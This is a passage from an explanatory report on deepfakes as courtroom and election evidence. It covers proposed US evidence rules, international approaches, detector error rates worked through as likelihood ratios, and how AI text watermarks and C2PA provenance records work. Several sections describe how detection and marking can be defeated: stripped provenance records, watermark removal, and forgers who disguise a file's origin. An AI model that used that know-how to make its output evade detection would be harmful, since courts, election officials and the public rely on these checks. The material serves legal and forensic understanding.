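3. If the challenger succeeds, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the jury never sees it.
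4. If the judge admits the item, the challenger can still argue to the jury that it is fake.

The third step is the main change. The judge who puts the chance that the recording is authentic at 40% can send it to the jury under the present rule, but would have to exclude it under the draft. A witness who recognises the voice would usually no longer be enough to get the recording admitted, because a good fake would fool that witness too.

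The procedure would also cover items that are self-authenticating under Rule 902. This could matter in influence cases because operators such as Dougan run websites that imitate newspapers.

### Two recordings put to the test

Suppose a former employee of the marketing firm gives the candidate's lawyers a phone recording of the firm's director ordering the 400 accounts to start posting. The recording is genuine, but the director says AI made it.

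Under the present rule, the employee can testify that she was at the meeting, and the recording goes to the jury. Under draft Rule 901(c), the director's lawyer could not block it just by saying that such recordings are easy to fake. But the director might sign a sworn statement that he never said those words. At the committee's May meeting, Furman suggested that a defendant might shift the burden fairly easily with a sworn denial. Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who drafts the committee's rules, answered that the judge would first have to find the denial sufficient, and that a simple claim would not be enough. If the judge does find it sufficient, the employee has to produce more than her own word. She may have the original file on her phone, a calendar entry for the meeting and a colleague who was there. But if the recording reached the lawyers anonymously through a messaging app,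 they may have only a copy with no history, and the judge could exclude it even if it is genuine.

Suppose the firm responds with a fake recording in which the candidate tells an aide to stage the pension affair to win sympathy. Under the present rule, the firm can get it before a jury if a former colleague thinks he recognises her voice. Under the draft, she might show that the file was created after the lawsuit began, or that she was abroad on the supposed date. The firm would then have to prove where the recording came from, which it can't honestly do. But if the fake mentions no date and the file has no metadata, she can only deny that it is real.

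In both cases the result can depend on whether a sworn denial is enough to start the inquiry, which the draft does not say.

| Recording | If a sworn denial is enough | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, with a witness and the original file | Admitted after extra proof | Admitted |
| Genuine, from an anonymous source with no file history | Probably excluded | Admitted if someone identifies the voice |
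| Fake, with evidence of fabrication | Excluded | Excluded |
| Fake, with nothing but the victim's denial | Probably excluded | Admitted if someone identifies the voice |

A low threshold for challenging a recording as fake protects victims of convincing fakes, but it also helps liars suppress genuine anonymous leaks. A high threshold makes both kinds of challenge harder. Judges could reduce the harm in either case by looking for evidence outside the recording, such as payments that match instructions a director gives in it.

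### How often judges see deepfake claims

The committee asked the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, to survey every federal trial judge. About 45% (931 judges) replied, and 15 of them (1.6%) said they had faced a deepfake challenge. Among those who had not, 82% said they would require some initial showing before considering one, and a narrow majority wanted the rules amended. The center released the results on 25 March 2026, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*.

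The survey is good evidence that lawyers rarely raise the issue in federal court. It is much weaker evidence of how many fakes get there, since judges can't report fakes that nobody noticed. One response described a defendant who had pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for fabricating audiovisual evidence that led to somebody else's indictment. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) identifies the defendant as a confidential informant in Texas. The government dropped the charges against the innocent person without giving a reason on the docket, and the fabrication came out in open court only when the informant was sentenced. Nobody has established that generative AI was involved. No judge ruled on whether the recording was authentic, so a count of challenges would easily miss a case like this.

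Furman noted that deepfake issues may appear in state courts before federal ones, for example in family cases, and the Justice Department was surveying the administrative law judges who hear benefit claims, often from people without lawyers.

### Arguments for and against a special rule

Supporters of Rule 901(c) argue that deepfakes differ from older forgeries because they are cheap to make, hard to detect and unusually persuasive. Jurors who have heard a defendant confess on tape will struggle to disregard the recording. Judges would see many more disputed recordings than any juror and could learn from them. Rulemaking is also slow. Even if the committee had published the draft in summer 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028.

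The main objection is that courts already know how to deal with forged signatures and doctored photographs, and that presenting fabricated evidence is a crime. Some members preferred to wait for real cases. *Deepfakes in Court*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, argues that judges can use the current rules to hold a hearing well before trial and exclude a recording if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. This approach would give the other side time to investigate without raising the standard for authenticity.

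The Justice Department worried that a special procedure would invite deepfake claims, delay trials and force prosecutors to hire experts routinely. It also predicted that judges would excuse criminal defendants from giving notice, since defendants are reluctant to reveal their strategy. Capra replied that prosecutors would have to meet the higher standard only after the defendant had produced real evidence of fabrication.

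Elizabeth Shapiro, who represented the department, asked how an honest challenger could produce that evidence if AI fakes are undetectable. Capra conceded the difficulty but pointed to other signs of fakery, such as which device a file came from or how it fits with genuine files. These signs can help catch a careless forger, but a careful one can put the file on a plausible phone.

The draft rule's limit to generative AI is also hard to defend. A video editor can splice real recordings into a false confession without any AI, and the victim needs just as much protection. But a rule for all alleged fakes would unsettle established law on authenticating social media posts, so Capra had reservations about widening the draft rule. The committee also struggled to write a definition that lawyers could apply.

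### Why both drafts stalled

On 7 May 2026 the committee postponed both drafts. Its members disagreed too much over Rule 901(c) to publish it for comment, and the revised Rule 707 differed so much from the published version that it needed a second round of comment. James Dever, the judge who chairs the committee above Furman's, favoured hearing from technical experts and practising lawyers first. The members agreed to discuss the two drafts together in the autumn. Furman acknowledged that this would delay the drafts by another year, which pushes the earliest date for Rule 901(c) to about December 2029.

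The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether either rule was necessary and how to word it, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from a group that lobbies on civil litigation rules. That month OpenAI warned that courts may lack a reliable way to spot deepfake evidence, and Meta also told the judiciary that deepfakes could cause it trouble, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). OpenAI's warning strengthens the case against leaving jurors to judge by eye and ear. It also strengthens Shapiro's objection, because a challenger who can't rely on a detector has less to offer at the second step.

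The drafts remain stalled. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, citing the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking relative to the technology, and the difficulty of defining AI. For now, a federal judge hearing the pension case would apply the existing Rules 901 and 702.

Neither draft would do much to help a prosecutor prove that a clip is AI-made. In September 2026 a New Hampshire jury acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole in what *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) describes as the state's first deepfake prosecution. Sandle takes the case as a sign of how hard it is to prove content is synthetic. Draft Rule 901(c) could keep a suspect recording away from a jury, but a prosecutor in such a case wants the jury to see the clip and be sure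 that AI made it.

### The "synthetic doubt" proposal for the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. Its judges decide the facts themselves, so they have less reason to screen evidence in advance. They can admit a doubtful video and give it little weight. The judges rely heavily on footage that witnesses post online. In 2017 the court drew on social media videos of alleged executions when it issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli.

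Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, proposes a procedure for objections that such material may be AI-made, which he calls synthetic doubt. It is an academic's proposal, and no ICC chamber has yet decided a fully developed objection of this kind. It has three stages:

- The proponent gives a basic account of where the item came from and how investigators preserved it. A decisive recording needs a fuller account than a background photograph.
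- The objector identifies a concrete reason for doubt in this particular item, such as a missing original or metadata that conflict. The objector does not have to prove anything.
- The judges choose a response in proportion to the problem. They can order disclosure, hear an expert, look for corroboration, reduce the item's weight or, exceptionally, exclude it.

The second stage is deliberately easier than the second step of Rule 901(c). The court's founding treaty forbids placing "any onus of rebuttal" on the accused, so a rule that made a defendant produce evidence of fabrication might breach it. Dashti argues that asking for a reason is different, and compares it with the existing duty to tell the prosecution in advance about an alibi. He accepts that the comparison is imperfect, because an alibi is a defence and this is an objection to evidence. If judges began to expect an expert report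 before considering the objection, the duty to give a reason would become the burden that the treaty forbids.

He would also lower the threshold when the other side holds the original file. That would help the candidate against the firm's fake, since only the firm knows where the file came from. A similar provision in Rule 901(c) would answer part of Shapiro's objection. But "proportionate" leaves a great deal to the judges, so neither party could know in advance how much proof a recording needed.

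Under Dashti's procedure, a documented detector alert about a specific face or stretch of audio could justify a closer look, but a screenshot of a score alone could not, and a missing provenance record would normally carry no weight. The procedure can't help when a genuine recording shows a staged event, as in the Nanterre case of the hired extras.

### Canada and Brazil

The Canadian Judicial Council released guidance for judges on AI and digital evidence on 20 October 2026 (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). The guidance creates no new law. It says judges should neither accept a "deepfake defence" merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it out of hand, and should decide on the rest of the evidence (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). One of its examples is *R. v. Medow* (2025),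 in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has also drafted binding rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes in civil cases, and the text is due in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, which both writes campaign rules and judges disputes under them, changed what an accuser has to prove. In February 2024 it banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown agreed to it, and required campaigns to label other AI-made content. Under rules like these, the pension candidate would have to show that the clips were synthetic, but not that they were misleading.

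An election court could go further and make whoever posted the clip prove that it is genuine. This is reasonable for a campaign that commissioned the advertisement, because the campaign has the original files and the accuser does not. It would be much harsher on a supporter who shared a clip without knowing who made it. In a criminal case, it would also conflict with the presumption of innocence.

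## How reliable AI detectors are as evidence

A rule like Brazil's, which makes an accuser prove that a clip is synthetic, assumes that such proof is possible. Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, reports that British ministers rejected calls in the House of Lords for a ban because they saw no "reliable" way to tell what is real online. South Korea has had such a ban since January 2024 and relies on detection software to enforce it. Both governments have a point, because a detector that helps settle a dispute about one clip can be nearly useless for searching through thousands.

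### What detectors look for

Developers build a detector by training a program on large collections of genuine and AI-made items until it can tell them apart. The program then scores each new item by which collection it more closely resembles.

In still images, the useful traces tend to be in texture and fine detail. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) explains that an image generator can leave its own statistical fingerprint, and that a face pasted into a real photograph may have a warped edge or compression that doesn't match its surroundings. Video offers more clues because the shape of the face, the light, the lips and the eyes have to be consistent from one frame to the next, and a fake can fail this test even when every frame looks right on its own. Some detectors also look for physiological signs, such as the faint changes in skin colour that a pulse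 causes.

Voice detectors mostly examine the sound spectrum, where speech software can leave patterns that a human voice would not. Text is harder to classify because it contains only words. One method measures how predictable each word is, since language models tend to choose likely words. Another uses a classifier trained on human and machine writing. Both can mistake plain human writing for machine writing.

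A detector can lose accuracy quickly when a new generator appears, because the new tool leaves traces that the detector has never seen. South Korean forensic scientists had to adapt to one such change. Older image generators, which train two networks against each other, often left visible distortions. Newer ones use diffusion, which builds a picture by removing noise step by step, and their output is much harder for conventional detectors to spot, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's election watchdog introduces AI solution to detect deepfake videos* (2025).

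Platforms also shrink and re-encode uploads, which discards some of the fine detail that detectors rely on, and more is lost each time somebody downloads a clip and reposts it. Someone who makes a fake can smooth the edges and match the colours before posting, although Gazis and colleagues point out that this editing may leave new traces.

General-purpose chatbots are a poor substitute for a dedicated detector, and their answers about whether a clip is AI-generated are weak evidence. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots in 2026. Most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the item themselves.

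### From a score to a yes or no

A detector usually returns a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items. The rates of false positives and false negatives therefore depend on the threshold, and a single "accuracy" figure shows neither.

In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) ran three open-source detectors on 2,000 photographs from Flickr and 2,000 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, collected from X in the week the generator launched in April 2026. Community Forensics, the detector with by far the most training data, caught only 150 of the 2,000 fakes and wrongly flagged one photograph. Its scores did separate the two groups, but nearly all the fakes scored below the standard threshold.

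An analyst could make that detector work again by lowering its threshold, but would first need images known to come from the new generator. An expert who sets the threshold after running the detector on the disputed clip is in effect choosing the result, so a judge should ask when the expert set it.

A detector's score of "96% likely AI" is a position on that program's scale, not the probability that the clip is fake. How many clips with that score are actually fake depends on how the developers calibrated the scale and how common fakes are among the clips people submit.

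### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items. Its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a flag is if the clip is fake than if it is genuine, is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Turning that into a chance that a flagged clip is fake requires a starting point:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × 18

If an election authority screens 1,000 clips, 20 of them fake, and its detector flags 18 of the fakes and 49 (5%) of the 980 genuine clips, only 18 of the 67 flags are right, or 27%. A flag multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 18 (90% divided by 5%), which raises them from 1:49 to 18:49.

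If a court has one disputed clip, and the other evidence makes it as likely to be fake as genuine, a flag from the same detector raises the odds that the clip is fake from even to 18 to 1. A flag in that case is right about 95% of the time.

An authority that screens in bulk should treat its flags as a list of clips for people to check. For 95% of the flags in the example to be right, the detector would have to catch the same 18 fakes while wrongly flagging fewer than one genuine clip in a thousand. A flag can carry real weight in court, but the party relying on it has to justify the starting odds that the clip is fake with other evidence. A clip that nobody suspected until a screening program flagged it doesn't start at even odds, because it is in the same position as the 67 flagged clips in the example. Running the same program on it again adds no evidence.

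In the screening example, the detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips, but a flagged clip has a 73% chance of being genuine. Lawyers can easily mistake the 5% for the chance that a flagged clip is genuine.

A clean result is also evidence. This detector passes 95% of genuine clips and 10% of fakes, so a clean result is 9.5 times as likely if the clip is genuine. If the marketing firm's director says that AI made the recording of him, and the odds are even before the test, a clean result lowers the probability that he is right to about 10%. This holds only if the detector can recognise the output of the voice software he blames.

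If 400 accounts post copies of the same six clips, a detector that is wrong about one copy of a clip will probably be wrong about the others, so flags on all 400 accounts are not 400 independent pieces of evidence.

### Error rates in recent tests

Some current detectors perform worse than the 90% and 5% in the example. In Ali's test of images, a classifier built on the SigLIP2 vision model caught 85% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 17% of the photographs, a likelihood ratio of about 5. An ensemble of SigLIP2 and a second model caught 79% and wrongly flagged 5.5%, a ratio of about 14. On a subset of 400 images, a commercial detector from Hive caught 168 of 200 fakes and flagged none of the 200 photographs.

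Hive's model had an advantage because it already recognised GPT-Image-2, but it named that generator as the most likely source for only 117 of the 168 images and chose another for the rest. Evidence about which tool made a clip therefore deserves more caution than evidence that AI made it.

The test may also understate how often detectors would wrongly flag a photograph taken in 2026 and offered as evidence. Its genuine photographs came from Flickr uploads made between 2004 and early 2014, and modern phones process every picture heavily.

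*Deepfake-Eval-2024*, published in 2025 by Nuria Chandra and colleagues, tested detectors on 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio that had circulated online during 2024, much of it from users of a free detection service run by the nonprofit TrueMedia.org. It scored open-source detectors by how reliably they ranked a fake above a genuine item, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. Their scores were 50% lower for video and 48% lower for audio than on earlier benchmarks, which leaves a once near-perfect detector close to guessing. The best commercial products were about 78% accurate on video and 89% on audio. If their error rates were the same for fake and genuine clips, those figures would give likelihood ratios of roughly 3.5 and 8.

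The best text detectors have improved. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared three commercial detectors and one open-source model on a large collection of human and AI writing. Pangram, a commercial product, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even on passages of 50 words or fewer. The open-source model did worst. A court therefore needs evidence about the particular detector used, because one detector's accuracy is little indication of another's.

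In foreign influence campaigns, a detector could mislabel a human troll farm as a bot network, because people paid to post in their second language may write in a way that detectors mistake for AI. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford, tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English exam for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the essays as AI-generated. Those detectors are now out of date, but an adjudicator should want to see a newer one tested on similar writing.

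### The FTC's case against Workado

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, accused Workado of overstating the accuracy of its AI Content Detector. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado advertised that the tool could tell human from AI text with 98.3% accuracy. The same advertising promised that a paid version could turn AI text into "undetectable AI content".

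Students in Norway, not Workado, built the detection model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% accuracy figure came from their tests on academic text. On a mix of human and AI non-academic text, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written items. Workado sold the model mainly for use on marketing copy but had never tested it on that kind of text.

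The FTC also misdescribed the detector's results. Its announcement gave 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content, and a senior official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the model caught. If that figure and the 74.5% accuracy came from the same test, and half the items were AI-written, then the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human text. A flag would then have a likelihood ratio of roughly 13, which is respectable evidence that a text is AI-written. The absence of a flag would be weak evidence of human writing, since the model missed almost half of the AI text. The FTC still had a sound case, because Workado had advertised 98% accuracy without evidence for the kind of text its customers submitted. But the coin-toss remark would mislead a judge weighing a flag from this detector.

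Workado settled, so no adjudicator ruled on the allegations, and the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) records that the company neither admitted nor denied them. The order became final in August 2025 and, with exceptions, lasts 20 years. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), it requires Workado to have evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness" for any claim about a product that detects AI text, images or video. Workado must also describe that evidence on its website when it makes such a claim.

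The order binds only Workado, but a lawyer can ask any vendor's expert for the same things, though the answers can be hard to get. A test that predates the generator in dispute may be worthless. Singh and Devi (2026), in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, argue that many forensic AI tools could fail the *Daubert* factors because vendors keep their algorithms and test data secret, so courts often don't know whether the data resembled the case.

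### How election authorities use detectors

Taiwan uses forensic analysis in something like the single-clip case. Under election laws amended in 2023, a candidate who finds a suspected deepfake of herself during the campaign can pay the police to examine it. If they identify it as a deepfake, she can send the result to the broadcaster or platform, which then has two days to stop showing it. Because she knows whether she said the words, a clip she submits is usually much more likely to be fake, before any analysis, than a clip checked in bulk screening. It could still be genuine, since a candidate caught on a real recording also has a reason to request an examination.

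South Korea screens for AI campaign material on a large scale. In the 90 days before an election, the law bans AI campaign material realistic enough to confuse voters, whether or not it harms the candidate. Whether the material was made with AI is therefore central to every case. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) reports that supporters sometimes ask the National Election Commission why it is interfering with posts they made as fans.

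The commission's staff first look and listen for signs of AI. If they can't easily tell, they run a program such as Aegis, which the National Forensic Service developed with an electronics institute, and then AI experts make a judgment. An official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the commission also checks Aegis against other models. Starting with human review makes sense because staff pass on mainly suspicious clips, so fakes make up a larger share of what the program analyzes and each flag is more likely to be right.

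Officials call their tools about 92% accurate, according to AFP's *AI disinfo tests South Korean laws ahead of local elections*, but that figure doesn't separate missed fakes from genuine clips wrongly flagged. On a test set that was half fake, a detector would be 92% accurate if it caught 99% of fakes and wrongly flagged 15% of genuine clips, or if it caught 85% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine clips. The first detector would be about 7 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine clip, and the second would be 85 times as likely. These are the likelihood ratios of a flag from each detector.

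By 20 May, ahead of the local elections of June 2026, the commission had asked for the removal of 8,832 posts, issued 32 warnings, asked for one investigation and filed two criminal complaints. One complaint concerned a would-be mayoral candidate in Ulsan, who posted a fake video news report, with an AI-made anchor, that *Time* magazine had chosen him to lead his district. Investigators could disprove the claim by checking with the magazine, but the use of an AI-made anchor also brought the video under the deepfake provisions.

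Criminal investigators also use this technology. The National Forensic Service used its detection model on 60 pieces of evidence in 15 cases in May and June 2025, 13 of them about presidential candidates, according to Financial News' *AI to Block Deepfakes* (2025). The model estimates how likely it is that each part of a recording is synthetic, and it is designed to handle files degraded by repeated uploading. The forensic service also plans to build it into its Digital Evidence Authentication System, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deepfakes Tracked by AI... Government Develops Analysis Model*. That would make the lack of separate rates for false alarms and missed fakes more serious, because an error could affect a criminal case under the deepfake law, which carries a maximum sentence of seven years in prison, rather than only lead to the wrongful removal of a post.

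Britain's Electoral Commission ran a smaller experiment around the local and devolved elections of May 2026. Its system analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten of these (7%) "really quite misleading" and referred them to platforms or the police, according to *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026). The other 137 were not necessarily detector errors, since some may have been AI-made but harmless.

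A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine posts would have produced about 150,000 false alarms from three million posts. The British system must have used a very strict threshold or filtered the posts in some other way first. Either choice can let fakes through, and the commission's figures don't include an estimate of how many the system missed.

When the Electoral Commission launched the pilot, it said that a human analyst would review every suspected deepfake before the commission acted. It eventually aims to warn the affected candidate within three hours of a clip being posted, without trying to find out who made it. For a warning, speed matters more than certainty, and staff can often check a false claim without deciding whether AI was involved. In 2025, for instance, when a video appeared to show the Irish presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, her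 campaign could confirm at once that she hadn't.

### Requiring corroboration

Because detectors make mistakes, Ali proposes that forensic examiners rely on one detector's flag only when another detector supports it. Ali notes that Scotland already requires corroboration for the crucial facts in a criminal case, so a single witness's testimony is not enough.

Ali tested the idea on the same 4,000 images. The counts below are from that test, and the likelihood ratios follow from them.

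| Rule | Fakes flagged (of 2,000) | Genuine photos flagged (of 2,000) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 classifier alone | 1,701 | 336 | 5 |
| SigLIP2 ensemble alone | 1,582 | 110 | 14 |
| Community Forensics alone | 150 | 1 | 150, from a single error |
| At least one of the three | 1,914 | 414 | 5 |
| At least two of the three | 1,389 | 33 | 42 |
| All three | 130 | 0 | Roughly 35 or more |

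Requiring two detectors to agree cut false alarms by about 70% compared with the ensemble alone and missed only 12% of the fakes the ensemble had caught. Requiring all three to agree produced no false alarms in 2,000 photographs but caught only 6.5% of the fakes. Ali calculates that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.18%, so the last row gives a minimum instead of an exact figure.

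The main weakness of the proposal is that detectors can make the same mistakes. If the three had erred independently, two of them would have wrongly flagged the same photograph about 19 times, but this happened 33 times. The Stanford essays are a more extreme case. If the errors had been independent, all seven detectors would have wrongly flagged the same essay at most three times, but they did so 18 times. An expert who reports that several programs agree should therefore have to show how often they are wrong together. Ali warns that detectors may become less independent as they grow and their training data overlap more.

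A single good detector may also outperform several used together. On the 400-image subset, Hive alone caught 168 fakes with no false alarms. Requiring at least three of the four detectors to agree also produced no false alarms but caught only 127. Ali did not compare corroboration with a stricter threshold on one detector, and leaves that to future work. Until someone makes that comparison, the case for requiring a second program is incomplete.

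Evidence from outside the software is usually better support, because it doesn't share a detector's blind spots. Kramer's emails to the magician are one example, and an invoice from a voice-cloning company would be another in the pension case. Such evidence also gives a reason to think the clip might be fake before anyone runs a detector, which the arithmetic requires. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar approach to another kind of algorithm in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It let judges consider a program's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending but warned that they could not base a sentence on the score alone.

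A strict corroboration rule would hurt a candidate who faces an untraceable fake, since a detector's flag might be nearly all the evidence she has besides her own denial. A judge could instead admit the flag, require the expert to give the detector's false positive and false negative rates for similar clips, and decide how much weight the flag deserves.

Agreement between detection methods is most useful as evidence when the methods fail for different reasons. Ali's fifth method looked for a signal that OpenAI deliberately placed in its images. It did not label any of the 200 real photographs as AI-generated, but it missed 164 of the 200 fakes, largely because OpenAI appears to have started adding the signal only on 25 April, four days after launch.

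## Watermarks and provenance records as evidence

Developers add watermarks and provenance records to AI output deliberately, so an investigator knows what to look for. False alarms are therefore rarer than with a detector, which relies on traces that a generator leaves by accident, and their rate is easier to calculate. But a check works only if the developer added a mark and it is still there when the file reaches the investigator.

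### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and often several candidates would make equal sense. A text watermark hides a pattern in those choices. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, describe a scheme called KGW, which is the easiest to follow:

1. The developer holds a secret key. Before the model writes each token, a formula uses the key and the previous token to mark part of the vocabulary as favoured.
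2. The model leans slightly towards the favoured tokens. If "grey" and "overcast" would both fit and the formula favours "grey", the model becomes more likely to write "grey". If only one word fits, the lean changes almost nothing.
3. The formula marks a new set of tokens at the next step, so no word has a permanent advantage and readers notice nothing.
4. Somebody with the key can later rebuild each set and count the favoured tokens in a text.

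People who have never seen the key also write favoured words by chance. The checker therefore measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

T is the number of words checked, γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that the formula favours at each step, and s is the number of favoured words in the text. If a comment is 200 words long and the formula favours a quarter of the vocabulary, a human author would use about 50 favoured words on average. If the checker finds 80, then z = (80 − 50) / √37.5, or about 4.9. On the usual bell-curve approximation, human writing would score that high about once in 2 million texts.

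The approximation flatters the evidence, because the exact calculation gives about 1 in 450,000. An expert witness should use the exact figure.

Shorter texts give much weaker evidence. If 20 of 50 words are favoured, the proportion is the same as before, but z falls to about 2.4 and the exact chance of a coincidence rises to about 1 in 70. Most social media posts are short, so a single post will rarely give a convincing result. Combining posts helps only if their wording differs. If 4 accounts paste the same 50-word comment and the expert treats the copies as one text, the count becomes 80 out of 200 and the apparent chance of a coincidence falls from 1 in 70 to 1 in 450,000. As with copied clips, the expert has to count each distinct passage only once.

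Google and Anthropic use a different scheme, SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the key and the last few words replace the random number that would otherwise settle a choice between acceptable words. The model still picks words such as "grey" and "overcast" as often as before, but someone with the key can test whether the choices match those the key would have produced. Confidence again grows with length, and it is lower for passages with little freedom of wording, such as computer code and strings of facts.

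### One match among ten million texts

Suppose an election authority runs the 200-word test on 10 million texts, all written by people. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 2 million, it should expect about 5 false matches, though the exact calculation gives about 22. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would produce 500,000 false matches.

Even so, a prosecutor who took one of those matches to court and quoted odds of 1 in 2 million would badly mislead the jury, because the chance that a match is correct also depends on what share of the texts are watermarked, as it does with detectors. If the 10 million texts had also included 1,000 watermarked ones that the checker caught, about 98% of the matches would be correct, but if they had included none, every match would be wrong.

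An investigator who already suspects the 400 accounts is in a better position. If the investigator tests one long comment from each, and each comment is different, the chance of even one false match is less than 1 in 1,000.

Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) argue in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that watermarks are better for measuring how much AI content is in circulation than for judging single items, much as health officials test wastewater to track a disease. The same approach could help with a large network. Suppose an expert tests 1,000 different posts with a loose threshold that human writing passes 1% of the time, so chance would produce about 10 matches. If 150 posts match, roughly 140 of them are watermarked, though the expert can't say which ones. That could prove that the network used AI, but it would not satisfy a law such as the Texas one, which requires proof about a particular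 video.

### Watermarks in pictures and sound

Images, audio and video are easier to mark than text because they contain far more detail that can change unnoticed. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) describes three main methods for images. One trains the last stage of the generator to leave a fixed signature in the fine detail of every picture. The other two shape the random noise the generator starts from, which the checker recovers by running the process backwards. According to United Nations University, Google uses its SynthID system on text, photos, audio and video. Simons (2026), in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*, reports that OpenAI has adopted it for images.

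These watermarks are built to survive ordinary compression and cropping, but not every determined attempt to remove them. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva cite research in which an attacker with moderate resources reduced detection to below 50% for all three image methods.

### Signed provenance records

A provenance record is a signed statement attached to a file. The main standard is C2PA, named after the coalition of technology and media companies that wrote it, and its records are called Content Credentials. A record can state which device or program created the file and list later edits. The company whose device or program made an entry normally signs it with its own certificate. When Claude produces a picture, for example, Anthropic signs the record, which contains nothing about the customer.

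A provenance record includes a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. A checker confirms that the hash matches the file and that the signer's certificate traces back to an organisation the checker trusts. If both tests pass, nobody has changed the file since the last signature, and the holder of that signing key vouched for the record's statement.

A signed provenance record can still be wrong or misleading. A camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged event, and someone who steals a signing key can sign false records. Edwards (2026) mentions in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* that somebody has already defeated C2PA on high-end phones.

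Provenance records are easy to remove and are often lost without any bad intent. A screenshot doesn't preserve the record, and many platforms strip it when they compress uploads. If someone alters a picture but leaves the old record in place, the hash no longer matches, which reveals the change. If the whole record is removed, the file looks like one that never had a record.

Susser and colleagues point out that a signature should break when anybody changes the file, while an AI watermark should survive changes. A surviving watermark therefore cannot show that the disputed sentence is as the AI wrote it, since somebody may have rewritten that sentence and left the rest alone.

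### What each result proves

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark found | The developer's system probably made or processed some of the content | How much it made, who used it, and whether the content is false |
| No watermark found | Very little | Whether a person, an unmarked AI system or a marked one made it |
| Valid provenance record | The signer vouched for this exact file | Whether the signed statement is true, and who the user was |
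| No provenance record | Almost nothing | Whether the file ever had a record |

A watermark is strongest as proof that AI was involved, but AI can be involved in many ways. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a person may have written the original and used Claude only to proofread, translate or summarise it. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the whole text carries the watermark even if a person wrote every idea in it. An immigrant who translates her own political posts with Claude would therefore produce the same test result as a foreign agency translating a script, and an investigator would be wrong to conclude from her result that no real person was behind the account.

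Recordings raise a similar problem. A program that reduces background noise in a genuine recording could leave a watermark on it, and the watermark alone would not be enough to tell whether the speech was real or invented.

The absence of a watermark is much weaker evidence than its presence. The hidden signal that Ali looked for was missing from 82% of the OpenAI images. If a judge thought an image from that test was equally likely to be real or fake, a negative result would raise the chance that it was real to only about 55%. That figure assumes that any fake came from a developer that uses a mark. The operator of the 400 accounts could have used a system without one, such as a downloadable model run on their own computer.

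A missing provenance record could become more informative if most authentic files carried one and platforms stopped removing them. California will require platforms with over a million users not to strip marks where that is technically feasible, according to Edwards, while the EU's code of practice only encourages platforms to preserve them. For now, treating a missing record as suspicious would mostly hurt people with older phones and sources who delete metadata to protect themselves.

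A watermark and a provenance record can also appear to conflict. A press photograph retouched with an AI tool could carry both a camera's record and an AI watermark. Both would be accurate, so a judge would have to ask what the tool changed.

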